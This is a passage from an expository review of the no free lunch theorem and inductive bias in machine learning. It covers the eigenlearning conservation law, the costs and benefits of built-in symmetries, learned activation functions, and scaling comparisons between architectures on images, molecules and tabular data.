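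The argument for the method was that it does about as well as any method people could use, but people cannot use the method itself. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, thinks this undermines the justification. One could instead justify the method by assuming that nature produces only computable patterns, but that assumption about the world is hard to assess. Ebtekar and colleagues regard their predictor as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing time, and leave aside the trade-off between time and data. Their theorem gives a standard of comparison but no guarantee about any real model. Goldblum and colleagues admit a related limit, that a transformer uses a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

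Wolpert says that work arguing for a general preference for simplicity "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior" and is completely consistent with his theorem. The mathematics supports him, and Ebtekar and colleagues agree.

The assumption can be quite weak, however, if the learner predicts probabilities and is scored by log loss. On any sequence of n binary digits, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most n bits plus a constant, while always predicting 50% loses exactly n. Suppose the constant is 10 bits, and a program of 100 bits might generate all 1,000 digits. The predictor then risks losing 10 extra bits to save about 900, which is worthwhile if the chance of such a pattern is above about 1.1%. Someone who is certain that every sequence is equally likely should still predict 50% every time. The argument also fails for definite yes-or-no guesses, because the learner can't hedge.

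### The dispute over general intelligence

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about the same questions in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people seem general only to themselves, and that they are bad at chess because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted part of what the no free lunch theorem implies, since any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and that such a system could in principle learn anything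 computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Hassabis's argument is compatible with the theorem, since a learner with enough data can memorise every case. It therefore shows little about how well a general system would learn from the limited data that people and machines usually have.

LeCun and three co-authors continued the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are limited. They use the theorem to reject definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cover every computable task, and propose judging systems by how quickly they learn new and important tasks.

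They also restate the theorem as the claim that a system that puts finite energy into a few tasks will outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many. This is a different argument, since the theorem holds however much energy a learner uses, and it is less secure because one skill can serve many tasks. If real problems share as much structure as Goldblum and colleagues believe, covering more of them may take little extra energy.

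In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses the theorem to argue against defining AGI as the ability to learn every task. Since all learners perform equally well on a uniform average over tasks, anyone who claims that one system learns well in general must assume that some tasks are more common than others. Majumdar proves a broader version by taking one task that a system does well and one that it does badly. The system passes a test made only of the first and fails a test made only of the second, so whether it counts as general depends on the mix of tasks.

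The proof is sound but shows very little, because its conclusion holds for any ability short of perfection. Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system fail, but the proof works only if the change is larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, a system that never fails on the current mix still meets the definition until tasks it cannot do make up more than 5%. Majumdar proposes that anyone making a claim about AGI should state the mix of tasks, the measure of performance and the resources the system may use.

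## The view that different tasks need different biases

Teney and colleagues found that tuning a network to one task often made it worse at others. The averaged theorem guarantees that a gain on some targets means a loss on others, but the losses could all fall on random-looking targets that never come up in practice. Their view that different tasks need different biases requires losses on tasks people care about. Kernel regression, a method simple enough to analyse exactly, shows how that can happen.

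### One set of labels, two explanations

A kernel assigns a similarity score to every pair of inputs. Kernel regression predicts a label for a new input by adding up its scores with the training inputs, each multiplied by a weight. It chooses the weights so that the predictions match the training labels. An optional setting, the ridge, lets the predictions miss those labels slightly. The ridge is zero below unless stated otherwise.

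Take the eight bowls of oatmeal again, with +1 for tasty and −1 for not tasty. Suppose a bowl has a score of 40 with itself, 16 with a bowl that differs in one feature, 0 with one that differs in two, and −16 with one that differs in all three. The training set has four bowls, all tasty:

- hot, bright and smelly
- hot, dull and odourless
- cold, bright and odourless
- cold, dull and smelly

Any two of the four training bowls differ in exactly two features, so their score is 0, and a weight of 1/40 on each bowl gives the right labels. Each of the other four bowls differs from three training bowls in one feature and from the fourth in all three, so the prediction for it is (16 + 16 + 16 − 16)/40 = 0.8.

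The labels fit both the rule that every bowl is tasty and the rule that a bowl is tasty exactly when it has an odd number of the features hot, bright and smelly. The prediction of 0.8 for the unseen bowls is nearly right under the first rule, which makes them all +1, and badly wrong under the second, which makes them all −1. Both rules produce the same training set, so the learner has to make the same prediction for both.

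Learnability is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the target and the learned function. It is 0.9 for the rule that every bowl is tasty and 0.1 for the odd-number rule. If the learner predicted another number p for the unseen bowls, the two learnabilities would be (1 + p)/2 and (1 − p)/2, which still add up to 1.

### The conservation law

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Eigenlearning Framework* that this trade-off is general. The learnabilities of the functions in any complete basis sum to n, the number of training examples, or to less than n if the ridge is above zero. A complete basis is a set of non-overlapping functions whose weighted sums can make any function. A basis for eight bowls has eight functions, such as four simple ones (a constant and one for each feature) and four complex ones (three that depend on whether two given features match, and the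 odd-number rule).

The proof treats learning as an operation that turns a target function into a learned function. This operation has three properties.

1. It is linear, so the function learned from the sum of two targets is the sum of the two learned functions.
2. Its results are always combinations of n patterns, the similarity scores with each of the n training inputs. They therefore fill a space of n dimensions.
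3. Repeating it changes nothing. The learned function already matches the training labels, so relabelling the training inputs with it and training again gives the same function.

An operation like this is a projection onto n dimensions. The overlap between its input and output, summed over any complete basis, equals n.

The total is easy to check with a basis of spikes, each nonzero on one bowl and zero on the rest. If that bowl is in the training set, the learner predicts its value exactly, so the spike's learnability is 1. If it is not, all the training labels are zero, so the learner predicts zero everywhere and the spike's learnability is 0. Four training bowls therefore give a total of 4.

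Simon and colleagues call this a stronger version of the no free lunch theorem, since it averages over only a basis (eight functions here) instead of all 256. It is also narrower, because it covers only one kind of learner.

### How a kernel divides its learnability

A function is an eigenfunction of a kernel if averaging its values over all inputs, weighted by their similarity to a given input, always gives its value at that input times a fixed number, the eigenvalue. For the constant function, the eigenvalue is (40 + 3 × 16 + 3 × 0 − 16)/8 = 9. For the odd-number rule, it is (40 − 3 × 16 + 3 × 0 + 16)/8 = 1. All four simple functions have an eigenvalue of 9 with this kernel, and all four complex ones have an eigenvalue of 1.

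Functions with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias and still use it to explain new results, as in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026). Simon and colleagues estimate the learnability of an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, averaged over random training sets, as

learnability = λ / (λ + κ),

where κ is the number that makes the total come to n. With four training bowls, κ is 3, because 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 4.

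They also estimate the expected squared error. For a noiseless target that is an eigenfunction with learnability L, it is

error = (1 − L)² × n / (n − S),

where S is the sum of the squared learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions. Here S is 2.5, so the last factor is 4/1.5, or about 2.67. A learner that always predicts 0 has an error of 1.

| Eigenvalues (simple, complex) | Learnability of a simple function | Learnability of a complex function | Error on a simple target | Error on a complex target |
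|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 9 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

The total of 4 is exact, but the separate figures in the first and last rows are estimates. Averaging over all 70 possible sets of four bowls gives learnabilities of 0.78 and 0.22 for the first kernel, and errors of 0.13 and 1.61.

Average error can differ between kernels even though their total learnability is the same. The kernel that favours simple functions has an average error of about 0.83 over the eight targets, compared with 0.5 for the kernel with no preference. By the estimates in the table, favouring simple functions therefore lowers expected error only if the target is simple more than 75% of the time.

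On a complex target, this kernel does worse than a learner that ignores the data. A single training example raises its error from 1 to 1.155, because the kernel fits that example with simple functions. Simon and colleagues show that early examples hurt whenever the target function's eigenvalue is small enough compared with the others.

A poorly matched bias can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs. One example is a task where inputs have 21 yes-or-no features and the label is their parity, meaning whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Simon and colleagues prove that a large family of kernels, including those that correspond to fully connected networks, needs at least 524,288 examples to bring the squared error on this task down to 0.25. A learner that assumes the label is the parity of some subset of the features would be useless for most other problems, but here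 it can usually find the subset from about 30 noiseless examples, because each example gives one equation about it.

### Where the law applies

Very wide neural networks behave almost like kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on their architecture. Simon and colleagues tested the law with ten points on a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks. Their estimates for single functions also matched the results of networks of ordinary width on simple artificial problems and on pairs of image classes.

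The law does not hold for every learner. Suppose a learner assumes that the target is one of the eight functions in the basis of simple and complex functions. It sees the hot, bright, smelly bowl and the three bowls that differ from it in one feature. Each of the eight functions gives these four bowls a different list of labels, so the learner can identify the target and predict every bowl's label correctly. Its learnability is 1 on each of the eight functions, for a total of 8 from four examples, which is possible because its predictions do not depend linearly on the labels. The averaged theorem still applies, so its average error on the unseen bowls over the other 248 targets is slightly above one half.

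Ordinary neural networks are not linear in this sense either, because training can change which features they respond to. *Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model* (2025) points out that a fixed kernel works well only if its eigenvalues match the target, and that one can rarely choose such a kernel in advance, so it proposes learning the kernel from the data. The law therefore explains how a preference helps with one target and hurts with another, but it does not limit what a real network can learn.

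The law also does not require a trade-off between any two particular tasks. A preference for simple functions helps with both "tasty if hot" and "tasty if smelly", and does worse only on complex functions. Whether the trade-off matters in practice depends on whether people need to learn both simple and complex functions.

### The cost of a false symmetry

A preference hinders learning less as data accumulate. With six training bowls instead of four, the estimated learnability of a complex function rises from 0.25 to 0.58. But no amount of data can overcome a hard constraint.

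Many architectures have a symmetry built in. A network is invariant to a change, such as turning a picture upside down, if the change never affects its output. It is equivariant if its output changes in a matching way, as when an object moves in a picture and the predicted position moves with it.

If the symmetry is real, the network needs fewer weights. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, studied this in a model that turns one list of 12 numbers into another by multiplying and adding. Without constraints it has 144 weights. If shifting the input along the list always shifts the output by the same amount, as in a convolution, 12 weights are enough. Learning p weights from n noisy examples adds an error of roughly σ²p/n, where σ is the size of the noise. If the symmetry is not quite true, the symmetric model also has a permanent error of ε², where ε is the size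 of the part of the target that breaks the symmetry. The two models have about equal error when

n = σ²(144 − 12)/ε².

The symmetric model is better below this number of examples, and the unconstrained model is better above it. The experiments used noise of 0.5 and a target whose symmetric part had a size of 1. With these values, the formula gives a crossover at 3,300 examples for ε = 0.1 and 206 for ε = 0.4. The measured crossovers were 3,357 and 224.

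When a symmetry was only partly true, a partly symmetric model was never the best in 60 combinations of ε and sample size. The exception was a target with a smaller true symmetry of its own, for which the fully symmetric model was best up to about 50 examples, a partly symmetric one from about 80 to 2,500, and the unconstrained one from about 5,000. In a small test with two-layer networks at ε = 0.4, the symmetric network had the lower error at 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) but the higher error at 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011).

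In real targets, a symmetry can hold for some inputs and fail for others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the lowest error that an invariant network can reach. Such a network must give the same label to all inputs that the symmetry connects. It does best by choosing the most probable label for each set of connected inputs, and it misclassifies the inputs in the set that have a different label.

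For example, suppose there are four inputs in two pairs, and the network cannot tell the members of a pair apart. The inputs in one pair have different labels and occur with probabilities of 40% and 30%, while those in the other pair share a label. The error rate is then at least 30%, however large the network or the training set. If the labels are numbers, the single answer with the lowest squared error for a group is the average label, and that error is the variance within the group.

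Their experiment on printed digits used a network that is invariant to quarter turns and mirror images, so it should confuse 6 with 9. These are two of the ten digits, and the network can classify at most half of their images correctly, so its error is at least 10%.

| Printed digits | Ordinary convolutional network | Invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% |
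| 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% |
| 8 | 93.7% | 95.9% |

The invariant network did slightly better than the 90% limit, probably because in some fonts a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6. Its accuracy on 8s also rose two points, since an 8 looks much the same after a half turn or a mirror flip. On handwritten digits, its accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, since a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

A third case is extrinsic symmetry, which connects real inputs to inputs that never occur. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) argued that extrinsic symmetry may help learning and that incorrect symmetry always harms it. Wang and colleagues showed that extrinsic symmetry can also harm it. In one test, a simulated robot had to push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right, and only shades of grey distinguished the two sides of the workspace. A network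 that treated mirror images alike succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

An incorrect symmetry can help when data are scarce. In the calculation by Mohammad and colleagues, a slightly false symmetry reduces the total error until there are enough examples to learn the part it leaves out.

Enforcing a symmetry can also limit what a network of a given size can represent. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two-layer networks and shows that a larger network can make up for it. Greater size does not remove the error from a false symmetry, because a rotation-invariant network of any size has to give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label.

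### Learned activation functions

A preference for simple functions is less rigid than a symmetry, but it could also suit some tasks and not others. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a 2025 study also led by Damien Teney, tested this on more than 20 datasets. It built on the finding that much of this preference in ordinary networks comes from the activation function, usually the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

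The researchers learned the activation function from data. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a fully connected network with the function held fixed. An outer loop then changed the function to reduce the error on held-out data, and the inner loop started again with new random weights. Finally, they froze the function and trained new networks with it in the usual way.

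**Image classification.** On four standard small-image datasets, the learned functions gave little or no improvement. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GELU, a widely used smooth version of the ReLU. The study concludes that researchers had already found a nearly optimal function by trial and error, largely on tasks like these.

For regression, the researchers then used the same images but had the network predict the class number as a quantity, so the correct output for an image of class 7 was 7. They measured accuracy by rounding each prediction to the nearest class.

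| Activation function | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Tuned on MNIST | 79.7% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 18.2% |
| Tuned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3% | 75.1% | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| Tuned on SVHN | 61.0% | 73.2% | 54.1% | 19.2% |
| Tuned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 22.6% |
| Tuned on all four | 76.2% | 72.8% | 45.0% | 17.4% |

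Every function beat the ReLU on the dataset it was tuned for. The function tuned on CIFAR-10 gained 6.5 points there but lost 19.1 on MNIST. In eight of the twelve cases where a function was applied to a new dataset, it did worse than the ReLU, although the study describes the transfer as positive. Three of the other four cases were on CIFAR-10, where the ReLU barely beat the 10% expected from guessing. The function tuned on all four datasets gained a little on the two harder ones and lost a little on the other two.

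These regression tasks are artificial. Classes of clothing have no natural order, so a small change in a picture can make the correct number jump. Such tasks suit functions that change abruptly, so the gains may be smaller for quantities that vary smoothly.

On 16 tabular classification datasets, ordinary neural networks were usually less accurate than boosted decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each column did better still and sometimes beat the trees. The resulting networks, like trees, had sharp boundaries aligned with single columns. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks did well where simple functions were enough.

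**Shortcuts.** In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and during training either half was enough to predict the label. When tested on pictures where only the photograph was informative, the ReLU network did no better than chance, because it had learned to use the digits. Different activation functions shifted the networks towards one half or the other, but with enough training even these networks relied mainly on the simpler half. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, and shows that, on this view, the feature a network relies on also depends on the number of training examples.

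**Arithmetic.** Some networks fit their training examples early but predict new ones correctly only after much more training, a delay called grokking. In addition modulo 27, where the sum returns to zero at 27, networks with a learned activation function reached high accuracy on new cases about ten times as fast as those with the ReLU, with almost no delay. The researchers also tuned functions on each of 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks and tried every function on every task. Functions tuned to one task averaged 54.0% accuracy across all 22, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU and 61.5% for a single function tuned on all the tasks together, so most of the benefit was common to the whole group.

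The study is good evidence that the usual bias is not the best for every task, because it changed little besides the activation function. But its networks were small and fully connected, and every experiment ran on one laptop. The paper also accepts that a preference for simplicity is "very effective *on average*", which is what Goldblum and colleagues need for their argument. The two sides disagree about how much a specialised bias adds.

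### Whether specialised biases conflict in practice

In later work on transformers, Teney and colleagues tested directly whether different tasks need conflicting biases. They tuned activation functions, and the similar functions inside attention, for each of eight small tasks, such as adding numbers, matching brackets and copying a sequence. They then trained transformers on each task using the functions tuned for the others. Few of the gains carried over, except between closely related tasks such as adding numbers and adding the same numbers written backwards. Many of the tuned transformers did worse than the standard one on other tasks.

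On a set of children's stories, by contrast, the tuned functions typically improved next-word prediction accuracy by about half a percentage point or less, and by just over two points in the largest models. The gains were somewhat larger on computer code. Functions tuned on one language or code dataset worked almost equally well on the others. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good compromise for text and code, but poorly suited to arithmetic. Teney and colleagues did not tune one architecture on language and arithmetic together, so their results don't show whether the conflict between them is unavoidable.

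*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) offers some evidence that different tasks may need different biases. The team used language models to write new activation functions as short programs, and kept those that did best on artificial problems whose test inputs lay outside the training range. One had about a third of the ReLU's error on those problems, but scored only 61.0% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, where the ReLU scored 73.5%. Another, a GELU with a small ripple added, scored 0.887 at carrying out algorithms on inputs larger than those in training, against 0.874 for the plain GELU. On ImageNet it scored 73.9%, slightly below the GELU's 74.5% but above the ReLU.

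Extreme specialisation therefore did a lot of harm to performance on other tasks, while a small change helped with one kind of task and did little harm to another. This fits the conservation law, because a learner can get better at learning useful functions by getting worse at learning functions that no real task needs. All of these networks were tiny compared with current language models. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between architectures may vanish with more data, but argue that a better bias would still matter because it lets a model learn from less data.

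## Does more data or pretraining remove the difference between architectures?

Goldblum and colleagues predict that one flexible architecture will catch up with specialised ones on most problems. They note that hand-designed systems for vision and language gave way to convolutional and other neural networks, and that transformers can now handle most of the same tasks. Teney and colleagues expect an architecture that suits its task to keep an advantage, especially when data are scarce. Researchers can test these predictions by measuring how the performance gap between architectures changes with more data, larger networks and more computation during training.

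### What theory allows

The gap in error between any two consistent learners shrinks to zero as the training set grows, but under the worst-case theorem it can still be large at any particular sample size.

In experiments, a network's loss often follows a power law:

loss = F / C^γ,

where C is the training compute, and F and γ are numbers that researchers fit to the results. Two networks with the same γ keep the same ratio between their losses. If their losses are 0.10 and 0.05 and γ is 0.25, a thousandfold increase in compute reduces them to about 0.018 and 0.009. The difference has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.009, but the weaker network still needs 16 times as much compute to match the stronger one, because 16^0.25 = 2. If the network with the lower loss also has the larger γ, the ratio grows with compute. If it has the smaller γ, the other network eventually overtakes it.

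### Images

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and applies self-attention to them, so it has to learn from examples most of what a convolutional network assumes about neighbouring pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) compared the two on training sets of different sizes. With 1.3 million training photographs, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million, the two were about equally accurate, and with 300 million the transformers were more accurate.

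In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion images. These networks matched the published accuracy of vision transformers that had used similar compute. At that scale, neither architecture's assumptions gave it a clear advantage on photographs.

Architecture still matters on small datasets. The large transformer that Goldblum and colleagues tested trailed a small convolutional network by 27 points on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) reports that building rotational symmetry into a vision transformer improved its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000. The largest sets of rotations and reflections helped most, even though the objects in these photographs are rarely upside down. The paper attributes the gain to the symmetry making the network reuse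 its weights, which constrains a flexible network when data are limited.

### Symmetry in physics

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how three to ten rigid objects move as they fall and collide. Researchers know that the symmetry is real in this task, because the laws of physics stay the same when the whole scene is rotated. The team compared a standard transformer with one that had symmetry under rotations, shifts and reflections built in and was otherwise as similar as possible, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

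The symmetric transformer had about half the loss of the standard one at every compute budget. The fitted loss was 0.14/C^0.236 for the symmetric transformer and 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard one, where C is the number of operations. By these formulas, the standard transformer needs about 21 times as many operations to match the symmetric one at the smallest budget, and 9 times as many at the largest. The ratio of their losses falls from 2.3 to 1.8 over the same range, and the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations. That extrapolation is very uncertain because the error ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the true ratio may be constant.

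Comparing the networks by operation count also overstates the symmetric network's advantage, because that network used the hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues report that training time could differ by as much as a factor of ten between two models with the same operation count. That could cancel most of the advantage in practice unless engineers write faster code for symmetric networks.

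In a second experiment, they fixed the compute and varied the number of distinct training examples. The symmetric transformer's lead widened as data became scarcer. But the standard transformer did just as well on small datasets when the researchers trained it on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the examples, a technique called data augmentation.

### Symmetry in molecules

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, which takes far less time than a quantum-mechanical calculation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. All four repeatedly update a description of each atom using information from nearby atoms.

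| Network | How it handles rotation | γ for compute | Loss falls by a factor of, for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 2.7 |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 3.3 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 5.8 |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 16 |

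The gap between the plain network and the symmetric ones grew with compute, whereas in the collision experiment it stayed about the same or narrowed slightly. The networks ranked similarly when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on the same hardware instead of in operations. Training the plain network on rotated copies of the training data kept it from overfitting a small dataset but left its exponent at about 0.14.

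This is the strongest evidence that architecture matters more at larger scale, but the four networks differ in more than symmetry. For example, each message in GemNet-OC depends on four atoms, and some of its gain may come from that. Every network also had to fit on a single graphics processor, and the researchers left out standard transformers because their training was unstable.

Studies of larger transformers suggest the opposite. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer only the atoms' types and coordinates, plus overall properties such as charge. With a billion parameters, it was competitive with a symmetric network trained on the same data with the same compute. It also learned to attend mostly to nearby atoms, and attention in its early layers faded at about the distance where designers usually set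 a cut-off by hand.

In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an assumption changes with scale. Their transformer learns rotational symmetry from data, but it can receive extra signals about the distances and angles between atoms. The table shows how its error changed when they removed both signals.

| Training structures | Parameters | Change in energy error | Change in force error |
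|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 35 million | +20% | +9% |
| 4 million | 85 million | +8% | +10% |
| 102 million | 35 million | +15% | +9% |
| 102 million | 85 million | −4% | +3% |

The signals were clearly useful unless both the dataset and the network were large. The larger network also ran about 3.6 times as fast without the signals. Removing the layers that let every atom attend to every other still raised the large network's energy error by 50%, even with 102 million structures. All versions also kept built-in rules such as ignoring the order in which the atoms are listed. Data can therefore replace some assumptions, but the experiments did not include a network with full rotational symmetry.

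*Zatom-1* (2026) compares its transformer with a version that has rotational symmetry built in. The symmetric version learned faster and scored higher on molecules. Data augmentation does not always make up the difference. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), larger transformers that relied on augmentation alone did worse than smaller ones, while a training method that also pushed the network's internal features to respect the symmetry scaled better.

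A learned symmetry also remains approximate. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested many published models on rotated structures. Models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000, while those that had to learn it scored near 0. Training set size alone did not predict how well a model learned mirror reflection, a related symmetry.

The symmetry error may be too small to matter for most uses. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that their transformer's imperfect symmetry had little effect on most of the physical quantities they calculated from it. The transformer matched or beat published models while using less compute to run. They also found a drawback to building symmetry in. Symmetric networks need much more compute as they represent direction in finer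 detail, so designers usually limit that detail. On a property of gold crystals that varies finely with direction, symmetric networks with too little detail often did no better on new structures than always guessing zero.

Symmetric networks do better for the same number of operations in the controlled comparisons, but large transformers without built-in symmetry can match them in practice. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether built-in physics helps at extreme scale as an open question.

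### Tables

In the 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn and colleagues, ensembles of decision trees beat neural networks on tabular data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues revisited this in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that they keep updating. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting many for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or not being a real prediction task. Only 12 of the 47 datasets in the 2022 study passed. They then tried 200 random settings for each tunable model.

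When several tuned versions of the same model were combined, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees. Trees remained strong but no longer had the clear lead they held in 2022. An ensemble of different model families, including trees and neural networks, did better than any single model, although some members contributed much more than others.

Pretrained models for tables have since changed the ranking again. A tabular foundation model is usually a transformer trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. It takes a user's labelled rows and new unlabelled rows together, and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. In the 2025 results, these models led on small datasets without any tuning, but one of them, TabPFNv2, could handle at most 10,000 training rows.

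TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 10 of 11 comparisons. *TabPFN-3* (2026), written by the model's developers, reports that this pretrained model led all others by 100 points on a subset of larger datasets, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. A version that spends extra time on each problem led AutoGluon, a strong ensemble that trains and combines several kinds of model, by 220 points, or about 78% of comparisons.

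Another pretrained model, Kumo-Tabular, has since taken the lead. It ranks first of 99 methods on a November leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), with 1,957 points compared with 1,000 for a random forest with default settings. Kumo-Tabular, also with default settings, won 94.6% of its comparisons.

No model wins on every table, however. Switching from Kumo-Tabular to the best method for each dataset would have cut the error by 4.4% on average. Part of that gain is luck, since the best of 99 methods on any dataset wins partly because it happened to suit the test rows. *FTFM* (2026) compares five pretrained models on each dataset, measuring error as the chance that a model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one. On requests for access by Amazon employees, EXAONE had an error of 12.9% and TabFM 14.2%. On data about biological responses to molecules, TabFM had 11.4% and EXAONE 11.9%.

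*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) reports that TabArena's datasets range from 748 to 150,000 rows. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about tables with millions of rows, where a model that must read the whole training set at once is at its greatest disadvantage.

A transformer now leads on tabular data, where tree-based models used to win, as Goldblum and colleagues would expect. But developers trained it specifically on tables, so its success also fits the view that tables need their own inductive bias.

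### Separating architecture from starting weights

Bencomo and colleagues tested how far meta-learning can make up for an unsuitable architecture. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks and adjusts its initial weights until one update is enough to learn a new task of the same kind. Their version also learned how far to move each weight in that update. They applied it to 430 small networks of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers, and LSTMs, which read an input in sequence and keep a running memory.

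In one task, a network saw five examples each of 20 handwritten characters, all from alphabets it had not seen before, and then had to tell the characters apart. Random guessing would be 5% accurate.

| Starting weights | Convolutional | Transformer | Fully connected | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 200 updates | 73.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 8.3% |
| Prepared on 30 alphabets, one update | 94.9% | 89.6% | 75.3% | 26.0% |
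| Prepared on ancient alphabets only, one update | 89.8% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 10.7% |

Pretraining cut the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from 62 points to 5. The lead was still 34 points when the researchers pretrained both only on ancient alphabets, so the built-in assumptions about images mattered more when the pretraining suited the test less well. On a simpler task, learning a rule such as "small and red" from ten labelled images, pretraining reduced the gap between the best and worst architectures from 7 points to 1.

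A third task shows how a learned bias can hurt performance. The networks were given noisy values of a remainder function, such as the remainder after dividing by 7, and had to predict the rest. After training on divisors from 1 to 20, their mean squared error was below 0.3 on new samples for those divisors, but above 50 for all four types of network on divisors from 21 to 40.

After a single update on 100 examples, which covered every possible input, each prepared network did worse on the new divisors than a network of the same type that started from random weights. One LSTM's error was 112.8 with preparation and 37.6 without. Bencomo and colleagues found that the curves one prepared LSTM produced resembled the remainder functions used in its preparation, although the new examples clearly contradicted those functions. These networks were very small, so larger ones with more varied preparation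 might extrapolate further.

### Pretraining as a bias taken from data

The results on remainders are what we would expect from the averaged theorem. Once the pretraining data are fixed, pretraining followed by training on a new task counts as a single learner, as cross-validation does, so the theorem applies to it. Pretraining helps on new tasks that resemble the pretraining data and can hurt on others.

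Pretraining can therefore make two architectures perform alike by giving both the same bias, and people often choose that bias by building their assumptions into the data instead of the architecture. In the collision experiment, the standard transformer caught up on small datasets because the researchers knew the symmetry and made rotated copies of the examples. Developers who train tabular models on artificial tables choose the program that generates those tables, and their choice reflects their beliefs about real tables.

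Architecture still limits which biases a network can acquire. After the same preparation, the LSTM reached only 26% on handwritten characters, while the transformer reached 90%. Bencomo and colleagues also found that architectures that did well from random weights tended to benefit more from preparation.

### What would settle the question

A fair test would give each architecture the same compute, but the winner can depend on whether researchers measure it in operations, hours or number of parameters. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) explains that, with a fixed number of hours on the same hardware, a network without built-in symmetry loses accuracy by getting the symmetry slightly wrong, while a symmetric one loses accuracy because it runs more slowly and trains on less data. Creed and colleagues note that the data efficiency of symmetric networks often disappears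 when researchers compare networks with the same number of parameters. The compute should also include pretraining, though a developer who reuses one pretrained model for thousands of tasks can reasonably divide that compute among them.

A fair comparison also requires tuning each architecture with equal effort, since better tuning and ensembling helped neural networks catch up with tree-based models on tabular data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned three of their four networks. For the fourth, eSEN, which improved fastest, they took the settings from earlier work because tuning it would have required too much compute.

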